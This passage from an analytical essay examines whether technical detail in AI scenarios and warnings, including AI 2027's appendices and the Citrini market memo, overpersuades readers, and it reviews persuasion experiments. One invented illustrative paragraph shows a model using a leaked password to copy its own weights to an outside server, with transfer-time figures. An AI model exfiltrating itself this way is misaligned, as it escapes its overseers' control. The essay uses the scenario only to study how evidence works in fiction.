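An advantage of 0.36 SD means the average person who wrote their own story felt closer to the risk than about 64% of those who read the expert's. The closeness results were almost the same in both experiments, but attitudes changed much more in the satellite experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years. In the science funding experiment, the attitudes of people who knew little about the issue shifted by 0.32 SD compared with the expert-story group, while other people's barely changed.

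AI gets a lot of coverage, so on this account a vivid story should change fewer minds about it now than in 2020. This is speculative, because the researchers didn't vary how settled people's opinions were.

The participants' comments are the most useful evidence about the effect of detail. The 14-month wait ranked second both among the things people said had worked and among the things they said hadn't. Some people could picture the delay because it had a number. Others thought the number was absurd, or accepted it but didn't believe that grant cuts would cause it. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one person found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Ashkinaze and colleagues concluded, "More specificity is not always more credible."

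But participants complained more about plausibility in the satellite experiment, where attitudes moved further. Evidently, a story can strike many people as exaggerated and still change what the group supports. About one in six of the satellite complaints were instead that the story described personal disruption without explaining how an attack had caused it or what policy would prevent it. The system had supplied plenty of physical detail, but not the explanation that mattered for policy.

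These experiments don't isolate the effect of technical detail. The As-If Machine group also had a personalised opening, wrote part of the story and got help from an AI. In the funding experiment, the expert's story had a different plot, about a girl cured of cancer. People may also feel closer to a risk without thinking it more probable.

### Video or long text?

*Let's Get Reel* (2026) tested whether the visual detail of film makes a scenario more convincing. It presented a foreign-policy scenario as an AI-generated video, a long text, a long text with AI-generated images, and a short text. The video did no better than the plain long text and slightly worse than the text with images, although the researchers had expected it to have the strongest effects on people's emotions and policy preferences. All three long versions did better than the short text on every measure except attentiveness.

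The long versions gave people more to picture but also more to read or watch, and Weisberg and colleagues had found that people prefer longer explanations. So the result is better evidence that video isn't especially persuasive than that detail makes a story more convincing.

No study appears to have varied the technical accuracy of an AI story and measured how likely readers thought its outcome was. The case that technical detail makes readers too confident in the outcome therefore relies on experiments that used mock jurors, references to brain regions, or irrelevant equations. Those experiments make it plausible that detail sometimes impresses people more than it should, but they don't measure any such effect in AI fiction.

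### Which details are evidence?

Skeptic's *The Rise of Decorative Neuroscience* uses "decorative" for irrelevant or oversimplified brain terms that prop up a claim. The word suits much of the detail in fiction too. A detail does evidential work if a reader can check it and the plot would fail without it. Here is a paragraph invented to show the difference:

> Priya Raman's third coffee had gone cold by 2:40 on Tuesday morning. Her start-up, Lanternworks, had spent $26 million renting 6,000 H100s for ninety days. The model had passed every safety test in week four, and nobody had tested it since. At 2:51 it found a password that an engineer had left in a public code repository. It began copying its own weights, 1.4 terabytes of numbers, to a server in Rotterdam over a ten-gigabit line, and finished nineteen minutes later.

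| Detail | Can a reader check it? | Does the plot need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cold coffee at 2:40 on a Tuesday | No | No |
| $26 million for 6,000 chips | Yes | Only to show that a start-up could afford the training |
| No safety tests after week four | Partly, by looking at how real companies test | Yes |
| A password in a public repository | Yes, such leaks happen | Yes, though another way in would do |
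| A server in Rotterdam | The city exists | No |
| 1.4 terabytes in nineteen minutes | Yes | Yes |

The cost works out at about $2 per chip per hour, which a reader can compare with real prices. The copying time is better evidence about the escape itself. At ten billion bits a second, 1.4 terabytes takes just under nineteen minutes to copy. Over a 20-megabit home connection it would take about six and a half days, long enough that somebody might notice. The copying time teaches something to a reader who had assumed that a large model couldn't be copied out of a building quickly. The mention of Rotterdam doesn't add evidence, since the city could just as well be Osaka.

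The paragraph never explains why a model that passed its safety tests would try to leave. This is probably the step that a sceptic doubts most, but the figures all support other steps, which few people would dispute. The LessWrong commenter who asked how Branwen's AI gets from the internet to the physical world made the same complaint about a much longer story. Readers can test for this by marking the steps they doubt, then checking how much of the detail is about those steps.

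Checkable details also let readers catch an author's mistakes. If a knowledgeable reader looks for mistakes and finds none, the story deserves a little more credit than one whose only details are things like cold coffee, which no one can check.

### The appendices to *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has technical appendices that readers can check. Its *Research* page introduces them as "detailed research supporting these predictions", and the timelines appendix comes with code. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of that appendix, calling its model "bad". AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published later that year, quotes titotal's suspicion that people took the scenario seriously because it combined a "compelling short story and seemingly-rigorous research".

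*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. It uses two methods. The simpler one starts from AI's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In March 2025 the horizon was 15 minutes at 80% reliability. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that it was doubling every 4.5 months, and gave a 40–45% chance to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

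The shrinking doublings add up to a fixed total:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder was a horizon of ten years. At 2,000 working hours to a year, and without the model's other adjustments, the curve reaches that threshold in about 37 months if it starts at 15 minutes and about 45 months if it starts at 15 nanoseconds. The starting horizon is the one careful measurement in this version of the model, but it has little influence on the answer, which depends mostly on the 4.5 months and the 10%. The 4.5 months was a judgment based on several trends, and the 10% was a guess.

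AI Futures Project admitted that it hadn't developed the reasoning behind this curve enough, but defended the shape. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so the doublings have to speed up at some point if such an AI is ever to exist. The authors now think they should have given the idea more weight. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't show when that starts or that 10% is the right figure.

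The second, more elaborate method began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and fitted a curve to past scores, which predicted that AI would match the best people in 2026. But the simulation used each forecaster's own range instead of that prediction. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The authors agreed that they hadn't made this clear enough. The curve may have informed their judgment, but deleting it from the code wouldn't change the simulation's results.

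Titotal also found that a graph accompanying the story, which showed AI's time horizon rising steeply, hadn't come from the model. The authors apologised and said Lifland had meant to replace it but ran out of time. They added that their model's central path rose more slowly in 2025, so using it would have made new results look like stronger support for them.

The most consequential mistake was in the code for how much AI speeds up AI research. In the team's example, AI should have made research 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Correcting this alone moved the median forecast nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of the team's own, moved Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end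 of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500.

AI Futures Project replied to the charge of unearned rigour by saying they had never claimed the certainty of physics. Their front page described the scenario as "informed by" trends, wargames and expert feedback. They argued that the alternative to a flawed model was "vibes" alone, and that people can't avoid making forecasts about AI, since anyone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on how soon AI will do a lawyer's job. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer to the appendix that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

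The reply is right that a rough model can be better than none, and that 30% is still a high probability for such an event. But it doesn't settle whether the appendices made the story look better supported than it was. Lifland told AXRP that the team had copied the computing forecast into the scenario. The timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. They influenced the spacing of some milestones, but the team didn't derive the story's dates from them.

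The story was only loosely connected to the model. Corrections moved the model's median by 27 months, but the story did not change. The story relied on the model only to show that 2027 was a serious possibility, and the corrected model still showed that.

As Marcus noticed, the forecasts in the appendix were less certain than the story. After Lifland allowed for factors outside the models, his median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Three professional forecasters had a combined median of 2033. Someone who read the appendix carefully might well have been less confident in 2027 than someone who only knew it existed.

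Most readers probably noticed the technical detail without checking it. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, defended the modelling and regarded titotal's public critique as peer review working as it should. A commenter answered that most readhave neither the time nor the expertise to go through the methods and are unlikely to see the critique, so they see pages of serious-looking analysis and assume that the authors know what they're talking about. Bell and Loftus's mock jurors made much the same inference when a witness mentioned a box of Milk Duds, though publishing the code and paying people to find mistakes in it is a far better reason for trust.

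## What do experiments with AI stories and warnings show?

Several researchers have given people stories, warnings or forecasts about AI and recorded what changed. To show whether the material persuaded people too much, a study has to measure their probability estimates, not only their concern, and it needs some way to work out how far the material should have moved them. Most of the studies have neither, usually because the researchers were studying something else, such as which messages make the public take AI seriously.

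### Short stories about AI harms

For her honours thesis, Tabi Ward led the study closest to fiction, which her team described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. They used ChatGPT to draft short stories about harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, dangerous chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the US, the UK and Australia, rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

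All the stories raised concern, and those about a single victim raised it by 0.06 points more, which is a small difference on any ordinary rating scale. Readers also found the single-victim stories more vivid, and this accounted for most of the difference. But the same readers rated vividness and concern, so some may have called a story vivid because it had worried them.

The most compelling story was about one victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. This story was hypothetical and the others came from news reports, but that evidently didn't make it less compelling, which fits Green and Brock's finding that labelling a story as fiction made no difference. However, a nerve agent is also more frightening than a biased face scanner, and Ward and colleagues didn't compare a real nerve-agent attack with an invented one.

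Everyone in the study read a story about AI harm, so part of the rise in concern may have come from answering the same questions twice. The study also cannot show whether concern rose too much, because nobody can say how many points of concern a story about a nerve agent justifies.

### A vivid essay for AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested people who already knew the technology. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who took part, 87 got past the reading stage. Each read a short excerpt from one of four works, chosen at random:

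- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field picked as a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future
- a summary of the case for worrying about AI by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that deals mainly with other technologies
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction

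Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but none of the texts had a significant effect. They found Russell's argument the most plausible and convincing.

Two participants saw the technical trend as the weak point of the reading's argument. One complained that the reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The other compared its talk of order-of-magnitude improvements to futurist Ray Kurzweil's habit of extrapolating computer power until it matches the brain.

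Field may be right to suggest that experts have settled worldviews that a short text can't shift, but the study was too small to show it. With about 22 readers per text, it would usually miss an effect of 0.3 SD, about the average effect of stories on beliefs in Rahmani and colleagues' analysis. The experts also read for only a few minutes, whereas Tetlock's experts had worked out whole scenarios themselves before their estimates rose. Because Field measured agreement instead of probability, the survey couldn't have revealed overshoot even if the texts had changed the experts' views.

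### Headlines and a "Doomsday" packet

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes a much larger project, which tested news headlines in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the US and the UK. One group read five headlines and opening lines that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style.

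The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently make people less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which participants rated as more likely than extinction.

The third experiment also measured capability on a ten-point scale. The increase was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the scale's length, compared with 6% on the five-point scale. It was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend partly on the scale people use to answer.

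The control group makes this good evidence that a few headlines can change what people say about AI. The change may be overshoot, since headlines contain so little evidence, but it may also be reasonable. The capability question asked how likely it was that AI would cause "or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone who had just learned that AI might be able to do something could sensibly give a higher answer without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi saw that the question mixed different things and later asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years. Even then, people answered on a scale from 1 to 10, where a 4 doesn't mean a 40% chance.

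Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*). For example, one version of a passage said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", while another referred to the mechanisms behind the models. Across 718 readers, the wording made little or no difference.

To check that reading could change views in a single session, the researchers gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. These readers became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The Bayes factor for societal impact was about 147,000, meaning the results were that many times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't. For safety testing it was 37. Views on whether AI would replace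 human workers stayed much the same. The results were inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the belief closest to the plot of most takeover stories.

The result for safety testing is weaker than it looks, because people answered different questions before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the second set drew more pessimistic answers, confidence would appear to fall regardless of what people had read. The result for societal impact is more reliable because the question was the same both times. None of the questions asked for a probability.

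Hou and colleagues concluded that the substance of a text may matter more than its wording. This is mildly reassuring about technical realism, since it suggests that readers don't respond only to how a text sounds. But the study varied only human-sounding language, and technical details such as a chip count might affect readers differently.

Studies with no comparison group have reported bigger changes. In *AI x risk in the news*, the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10 before and after real media coverage of AI extinction risk. The median rose by more than 2.5 points after an item from the Economist. In a small pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of people said that about three minutes of material had made them more concerned. Some of this change is probably real, but people who have just read an alarming article can guess what the researchers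 expect, and neither study compared them with people who hadn't read it.

### Does an earlier date alarm people more?

Dates are among the most memorable details in realistic AI fiction. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of dates in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group got no date.

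Taken together, the groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more in favour of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Forecasting an earlier date generally made no difference.

According to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an account from Menon's university, UC Merced, 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. The researchers thought it might have seemed more credible than the earlier dates. That would count against the idea that a dramatic date makes a scenario more gripping. However, a significant result for 2060 alone doesn't prove that it raised worry more than the other dates did.

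Participants also estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and these estimates barely changed. The estimates come closer to measuring overshoot, because a date can turn out right or wrong. If anything, participants may have changed their estimates too little, since someone who had never heard an expert forecast might reasonably change theirs quite a lot after reading one. But the study can't show whether the estimates moved too much or too little without a figure for how much a short report of expert opinion should count.

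### Choosing between messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings about AI would make people act, for instance by signing a petition. They showed 1,063 Americans messages from a set of 18 on six themes, four at a time, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

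This ranking seems to conflict with the success of Ward's nerve-agent story, but that story had an identifiable victim, which a general warning about extinction lacks. People in both studies may have responded more strongly to dangers they could picture happening to someone.

The test measured which messages people preferred, so it can't show whether any message changed a belief, let alone changed it too much. Because people had to choose, some theme would have come last even if all 18 messages were persuasive.

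Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to the public because people have a poor intuitive grasp of exponential growth. If they're right, a writer who follows the technical trends faithfully could produce a story that most people find less believable. That would limit how persuasive technical realism can be, but they didn't test the scenario on anyone.

### Two surveys that asked for probabilities

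*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024) describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans by the research group AI Impacts. Participants estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then answered the question again.

In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. The researchers then removed the counterarguments for the main poll of 500 people, in which 20% raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to move up or down, a gap at least as wide as this one (roughly 100 people against 75) would occur about 7% of the time.

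So leaving out the other side may matter more than anything in the argument itself, and most catastrophe stories also leave it out. Still, the first poll included only 40 people.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it contained only the claim that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, although it ranked third from last at raising their estimates of the probability of human extinction. It is the only material in any of these studies for which the right change in estimate is obvious, and because that change is zero, anyone who raised their estimate because of the decoy should not have. But some people would have given a slightly different number the second time whatever they had read, and the poll provides no way to separate them from those the decoy persuaded.

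The answer format also affected people's estimates. They gave substantially lower probabilities when they picked a range from a set of buttons, perhaps because two of the buttons were for less than 1% and 1–5%.

The least effective argument was that many experts take the risk seriously. It included 5% as an example of experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction. A commenter suggested that participants who had started with higher estimates were moving towards that figure. The average starting estimate was 24%, so this would be a reasonable response for many of them, and a warning can evidently give people good reason to worry less.

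The other survey took place at a March 2026 talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares summarised the book's case in about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

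The question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The median moved from the 40–60% category to the 60–80% category, but the size of that shift mostly reflects the width of the categories.

People who knew a little about the subject beforehand moved up by 12 points on average, those who knew a moderate amount by 10, and those who knew a great deal by 3. The ten self-described experts moved down by 4, though only two of them changed their answers. Sensible updating would produce this pattern, because newcomers have more to learn from a good argument, but so would a persuasive speaker if newcomers were easier to sway.

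The survey can't distinguish between those explanations, because it had no control group and no standard for judging the answers. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with Soares, who later co-wrote the paper. Kestin and Soares compare the results with a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 5% and an average of 16% to a similar question. If those figures are the standard, the audience was already far too worried before Soares began, but the researchers' question didn't include the assumption about unimpeded development, and AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys.

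### Which answers changed?

| Study | Probability or forecast | Concern and similar ratings | Policy support | Can it reveal overshoot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | Not asked | Rose, slightly more for one victim | Not asked | No |
| Field | Not asked | No significant change | Not asked | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Rating scales only | AI seemed more capable of causing catastrophe | Not part of the main analysis | No |
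| Hou and colleagues | Not asked | Worse view of AI's impact and of safety testing | Not asked | No |
| Menon and Zhang | Expected dates barely changed | Rose when the researchers combined all three dates | No change | No, it has a forecast but no standard |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not asked | Preferences between messages only | Not asked | No |
| AI Impacts | Up about 1.3 points without counterarguments | Not asked | Not asked | Only for the decoy, and only weakly |
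| Kestin and Soares | Up about 6 points | Confidence in their answers rose | Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96% | No, it has probabilities but no standard |

Concern rises fairly easily, at least among the general public, but policy views have been harder to change. The only increase in the table is in agreement with a broad statement about priorities, which nearly everyone at the Harvard talk already accepted.

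A climate experiment had a similar outcome. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report or an AI-generated letter from the future, written as if by an unnamed person or by the parent's own future child. Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathic concern for future generations than the report did, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity. The satellite story in the As-If Machine experiments did change policy attitudes, though on a subject about which few people had firm opinions.

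In the two AI surveys that asked for a probability, the average changed by only a few points, and none of the material was a full-length story.

### Who decides how far people should move?

Suppose a gripping story raises a reader's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 5%. A researcher might judge whether that is too much by comparing the new figure with expert opinion, but experts disagree widely. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an attempt to bring two camps together. Eleven sceptics, most of them forecasters with outstanding records, spent eight weeks in 2023 discussing the evidence with eleven experts who were worried about AI.

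The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, partly for reasons unrelated to the discussions. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. The reader's 5% is about 40 times the sceptics' final figure and a quarter of the worried group's.

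However, overshoot depends on how much a reader's estimate changes, not on where it ends up. A reader who starts at 1% and learns nothing relevant should stay at 1%, even if the true risk is 20%. Researchers can therefore study overshoot without settling how dangerous AI is, but they need to know what information a text contains and how much it should change that reader's estimate. Even that is partly in dispute, because the sceptics gave less weight than the worried experts to theoretical arguments with many steps, and a scenario is usually such an argument.

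### The missing experiment

A better experiment would keep the plot the same and change only the technical detail. It would need five groups, assigned at random, to read:

- a story with accurate technical detail
- the same story with inaccurate detail that looks just as good to a layperson
- the same story at the same length, with everyday detail in place of the technical kind
- a plain report containing the facts and steps from the accurate story
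- an unrelated text

The invented story about Lanternworks, the start-up whose model copies itself to Rotterdam, could be written in three versions. The accurate version would keep the nineteen-minute transfer over a fast line. The inaccurate version would claim that the transfer took nineteen minutes over a home connection, when it would really take days. The version without technical detail would say only that the model copied itself abroad before anyone noticed, and might include more about Priya Raman's coffee instead.

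If the accurate and inaccurate versions raised credence equally, and both raised it more than the version about coffee, readers would be responding to the look of the figures. That wouldn't quite prove overshoot, because a reader who can't check a figure may have good reason to trust an author who seems well informed. The researchers could address this by telling everyone at the start that some of the texts contain invented figures, so that readers would have much less reason to trust numbers they hadn't checked.

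Comparing the accurate story with the plain report would show what the story form adds. Powdthavee and colleagues made this kind of comparison between their letters and the climate report, but they did not ask for probabilities.

Participants should type in their credences, because buttons changed the answers so much in the AI Impacts polls. They would give credences for the bare outcome, the particular scenario, and the main alternatives, including the possibility that nothing goes badly wrong. If those alternatives are exclusive and cover every case, their credences must total 100%. Tetlock's experts failed this check, which works however dangerous AI turns out to be.

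Readers' own answers can supply another standard. After the story, researchers could also ask people how likely it is that a feasible path to catastrophe exists, and how likely a catastrophe is if it does. Multiplying the two gives the credence they should hold. The reader in the earlier example says 15% when their answers imply 3.6%, so their credence is too high by this standard. Sceptics and worried experts can agree on that even if they disagree with the reader's answers.

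Asking for all this before the reading could make participants stick to their first answers or guess the study's purpose, so some extra participants should answer only afterward.

Everyone would then answer again several weeks later, once the feeling of the story has faded. Appel, Krause and colleagues did something similar in *Meaning Through Fiction*, which compared a full-length film about a humanoid robot with a control film and took measurements at two points in time. The group that read the unrelated text matters most at this stage, because the news will also have changed people's minds. According to *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, awareness of the danger was already rising quickly at the time of that survey.

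None of this would be especially hard to organise. If credences have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between them. Adjusting for people's earlier answers could cut that to about 800 per group, if those answers have a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones. Five groups would then need 4,000 people, plus extra to allow for dropouts. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than twice as many. Hou and colleagues paid each person $16.50 for a session that averaged 38 minutes. At that rate, the first round would cost about $66,000 for 4,000 people.

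Experts could spot the wrong figures, but they would be harder to test. Field had to email 1,090 people to get 87 through a reading that took less than five minutes.

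## What happened when realistic scenarios reached large audiences?

Nobody has run that experiment, but in February 2026 a realistic AI scenario reached a large audience, including readers who could act on it within hours by selling shares. On Sunday 22 February, CitriniResearch and its co-author Alap Shah published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a memo written as if from 2028, under the headline "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The social media post that launched it got 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by more than 800 points, and many people blamed the memo.

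### The memo from 2028

The memo has two dates at the top: 22 February 2026, crossed out, and 30 June 2028. It opens with the news that US unemployment has reached 10.2%, when the real rate in early 2026 was about 4.3%. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. A preface calls all this "a scenario, not a prediction". The crisis develops in six steps:

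1. In late 2025, AI coding tools become good enough for companies to copy the software they rent. Suppliers have to cut their prices, and one customer gets a 30% discount.
2. Software companies lay off staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers do the same, which costs the software companies more income, because they charge for each employee who uses their product.
3. AI shopping agents compare every price and avoid every fee. DoorDash loses the customers who used it out of habit, and the agents pay in digital currency to escape the 2–3% fee on card payments.
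4. Laid-off professionals spend less. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar jobs cuts non-essential spending by 3–4%. Companies respond to weak sales by buying more AI and laying off more people.
5. Software companies that investors bought with borrowed money default on their loans, and the losses reach life insurers. Shares crash in November 2027.
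6. Homeowners with excellent credit start to miss mortgage payments. If that becomes a full mortgage crisis, the authors expect the S&P 500 to fall to about 3,500.

Much of the detail imitates what investors read every day, with invented headlines from Bloomberg, Reuters and the *Financial Times*. In one, the software company ServiceNow cuts 15% of its workforce and its shares fall 18%. Other details are real. Two private-equity firms bought the customer-service software company Zendesk for $10.2 billion in 2022, using a $5 billion loan made on the assumption that its subscription income would continue. Readers can check that loan, but they can conclude from it only that a default would be large, not that one is likely.

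Literary Hub's *This week the stock market lost $200 billion over a short story* praised the writing and doubted that the argument would have had as much impact without the fictional setting. Shah told Bloomberg that he wanted to "galvanize folks a little bit" and that the software business "won't erode overnight". That article, *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (ThinkAdvisor, 2026), suggests that the week's market dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work ...".

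### Other news that Monday

The S&P 500 fell 1.0% on 23 February and the Dow fell 1.7%. Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) stated that the memo "sent markets tumbling". But the Associated Press report on the day's trading, Choe's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026), doesn't mention the memo.

President Trump had also raised a new tariff on imports from 10% to 15% on Saturday, a day after announcing it. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) reports that the European Union was pausing approval of its trade deal with the United States. Shares of companies that rely on imports fell, including the furniture seller Williams-Sonoma (6.0%) and Nike (3.6%). Airline shares fell because of a snowstorm.

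IBM fell 13.1%, its worst day since 2000, but Citrini never mentions IBM. ThinkAdvisor's *S&P 500 Rebounds as Anthropic Update Tempers AI Angst* (2026) links the fall to the AI company Anthropic's announcement that its Claude Code tool can help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs on IBM computers. The security company CrowdStrike lost 9.8%, which Choe connects with another Anthropic tool that looks for security flaws in code. Some reporters confused these companies with the ones in the memo. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, wrote that many stocks "named in the report" had tanked, then immediately mentioned Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, none of which the memo names.

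Investors had also been selling for weeks. On 12 February, ten days before the memo, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as investors dumped companies that AI might hurt, according to Choe's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026). The fall after the memo was smaller. In *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, Sosnick (2026) lists the industries whose shares had already fallen: software, insurance brokers, wealth managers, property brokers and logistics. Some of these falls had minor triggers, including a logistics product from a tiny company that used to make karaoke machines.

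### Did the companies in the memo fall further?

If the memo caused the selling, shares of the companies it names should have fallen further than shares of similar companies it leaves out. News reports from the day allow a rough comparison.

| Type of company | Fall if named in the memo | Fall if not named |
|---|---|---|
| Cards and consumer lending | American Express 7.2%, Capital One 8.8%, Mastercard about 6% | – |
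| Private equity and private credit | KKR 8.9%, Blue Owl 3.4% | Ares 7.0% |
| Software and computing | – | IBM 13.1%, Datadog 11.3%, CrowdStrike 9.8%, AppLovin 9.1% |
| Travel booking | – | Expedia 7.4% |
| Delivery and freight | Uber more than 4% | C.H. Robinson 6.8% |

(The figures for Mastercard and Uber come from Digit.fyi, a technology news site.)

The companies named in the memo don't stand out in the table. But reporters pick the day's biggest losers, so the table would leave out an unnamed company whose shares hardly moved. The memo could also have hurt companies without naming them. For example, it describes travel booking sites as an early casualty, which may have worried Expedia's shareholders.

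A proper test would be an event study, which compares a share's movement around an event with the movement its history would predict. If American Express shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, they should fall 1.2% when the market falls 1.0%, and the other 6 points of Monday's fall would be abnormal. That would show that something happened to American Express, but not that the memo caused the fall, because the tariffs and Anthropic's announcements also affected trading that day.

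Nobody seems to have published an event study of the memo. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) designs one, but for announcements about what AI agents can do. Even a good study of the memo might mislead. In *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) show that the usual methods are biased when the model of normal returns is wrong, which they consider almost certain, and that the bias is especially severe in volatile periods. The share prices of similar companies also tend to move together on ordinary days.

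The fall in card companies' shares is the best evidence that the memo mattered. Card companies weren't among the industries on Sosnick's list of earlier AI sell-offs, and none of the day's reports mentions an announcement that would explain the fall. *Stock Market Update* attributes it to fears that AI could slow spending by high earners, which is close to the memo's argument about American Express. Traders also cited the memo as a reason for falling software and payments shares, according to a CNBC report that Digit.fyi describes.

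Sosnick, of the broker Interactive Brokers, wrote at midday that people were calling the memo the immediate cause of the selling. He hadn't read it and was relying on news articles about it. If many traders also knew the memo only from news articles, they sold because of a short summary, and neither absorption in the story nor its invented headlines can have influenced them directly. Both may still have helped the memo spread earlier.

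The memo probably contributed to the falls in the share prices of card companies and perhaps delivery companies. Other causes better explain the falls in IBM and CrowdStrike. It is unclear how much of the S&P 500's 1% fall was due to the memo.

### The recovery and the replies

On Tuesday the S&P 500 rose 0.8%, recovering nearly three-quarters of Monday's loss. IBM's shares rose only 2.7%. Investors may have realised they had overreacted to a story, but they also had new information. Choe's *The AI love-hate trade roars* (2026) reports that the chip-maker AMD had announced a large deal with Meta, and that Anthropic had presented business tools that seemed to work with existing software instead of replacing it.

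That day the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by Frank Flight. It starts by noting that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year and that the share of people using AI every day at work was fairly stable. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, because reorganising a company is expensive. Replacing white-collar workers would also take far more computing power than companies were using. The extra demand would push up the price of computing power, perhaps until people were cheaper for some tasks.

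Citadel Securities also argued from accounting that a country's measured output can't rise while total demand collapses, because somebody must be buying that output. This is a good objection to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. It's weaker against the rest of the memo, in which technology companies keep spending $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres and real output falls for two quarters running by mid-2027. Accounting can't rule out a recession, because investment, government spending and extra spending by those who benefit might not make up for what laid-off workers stop buying.

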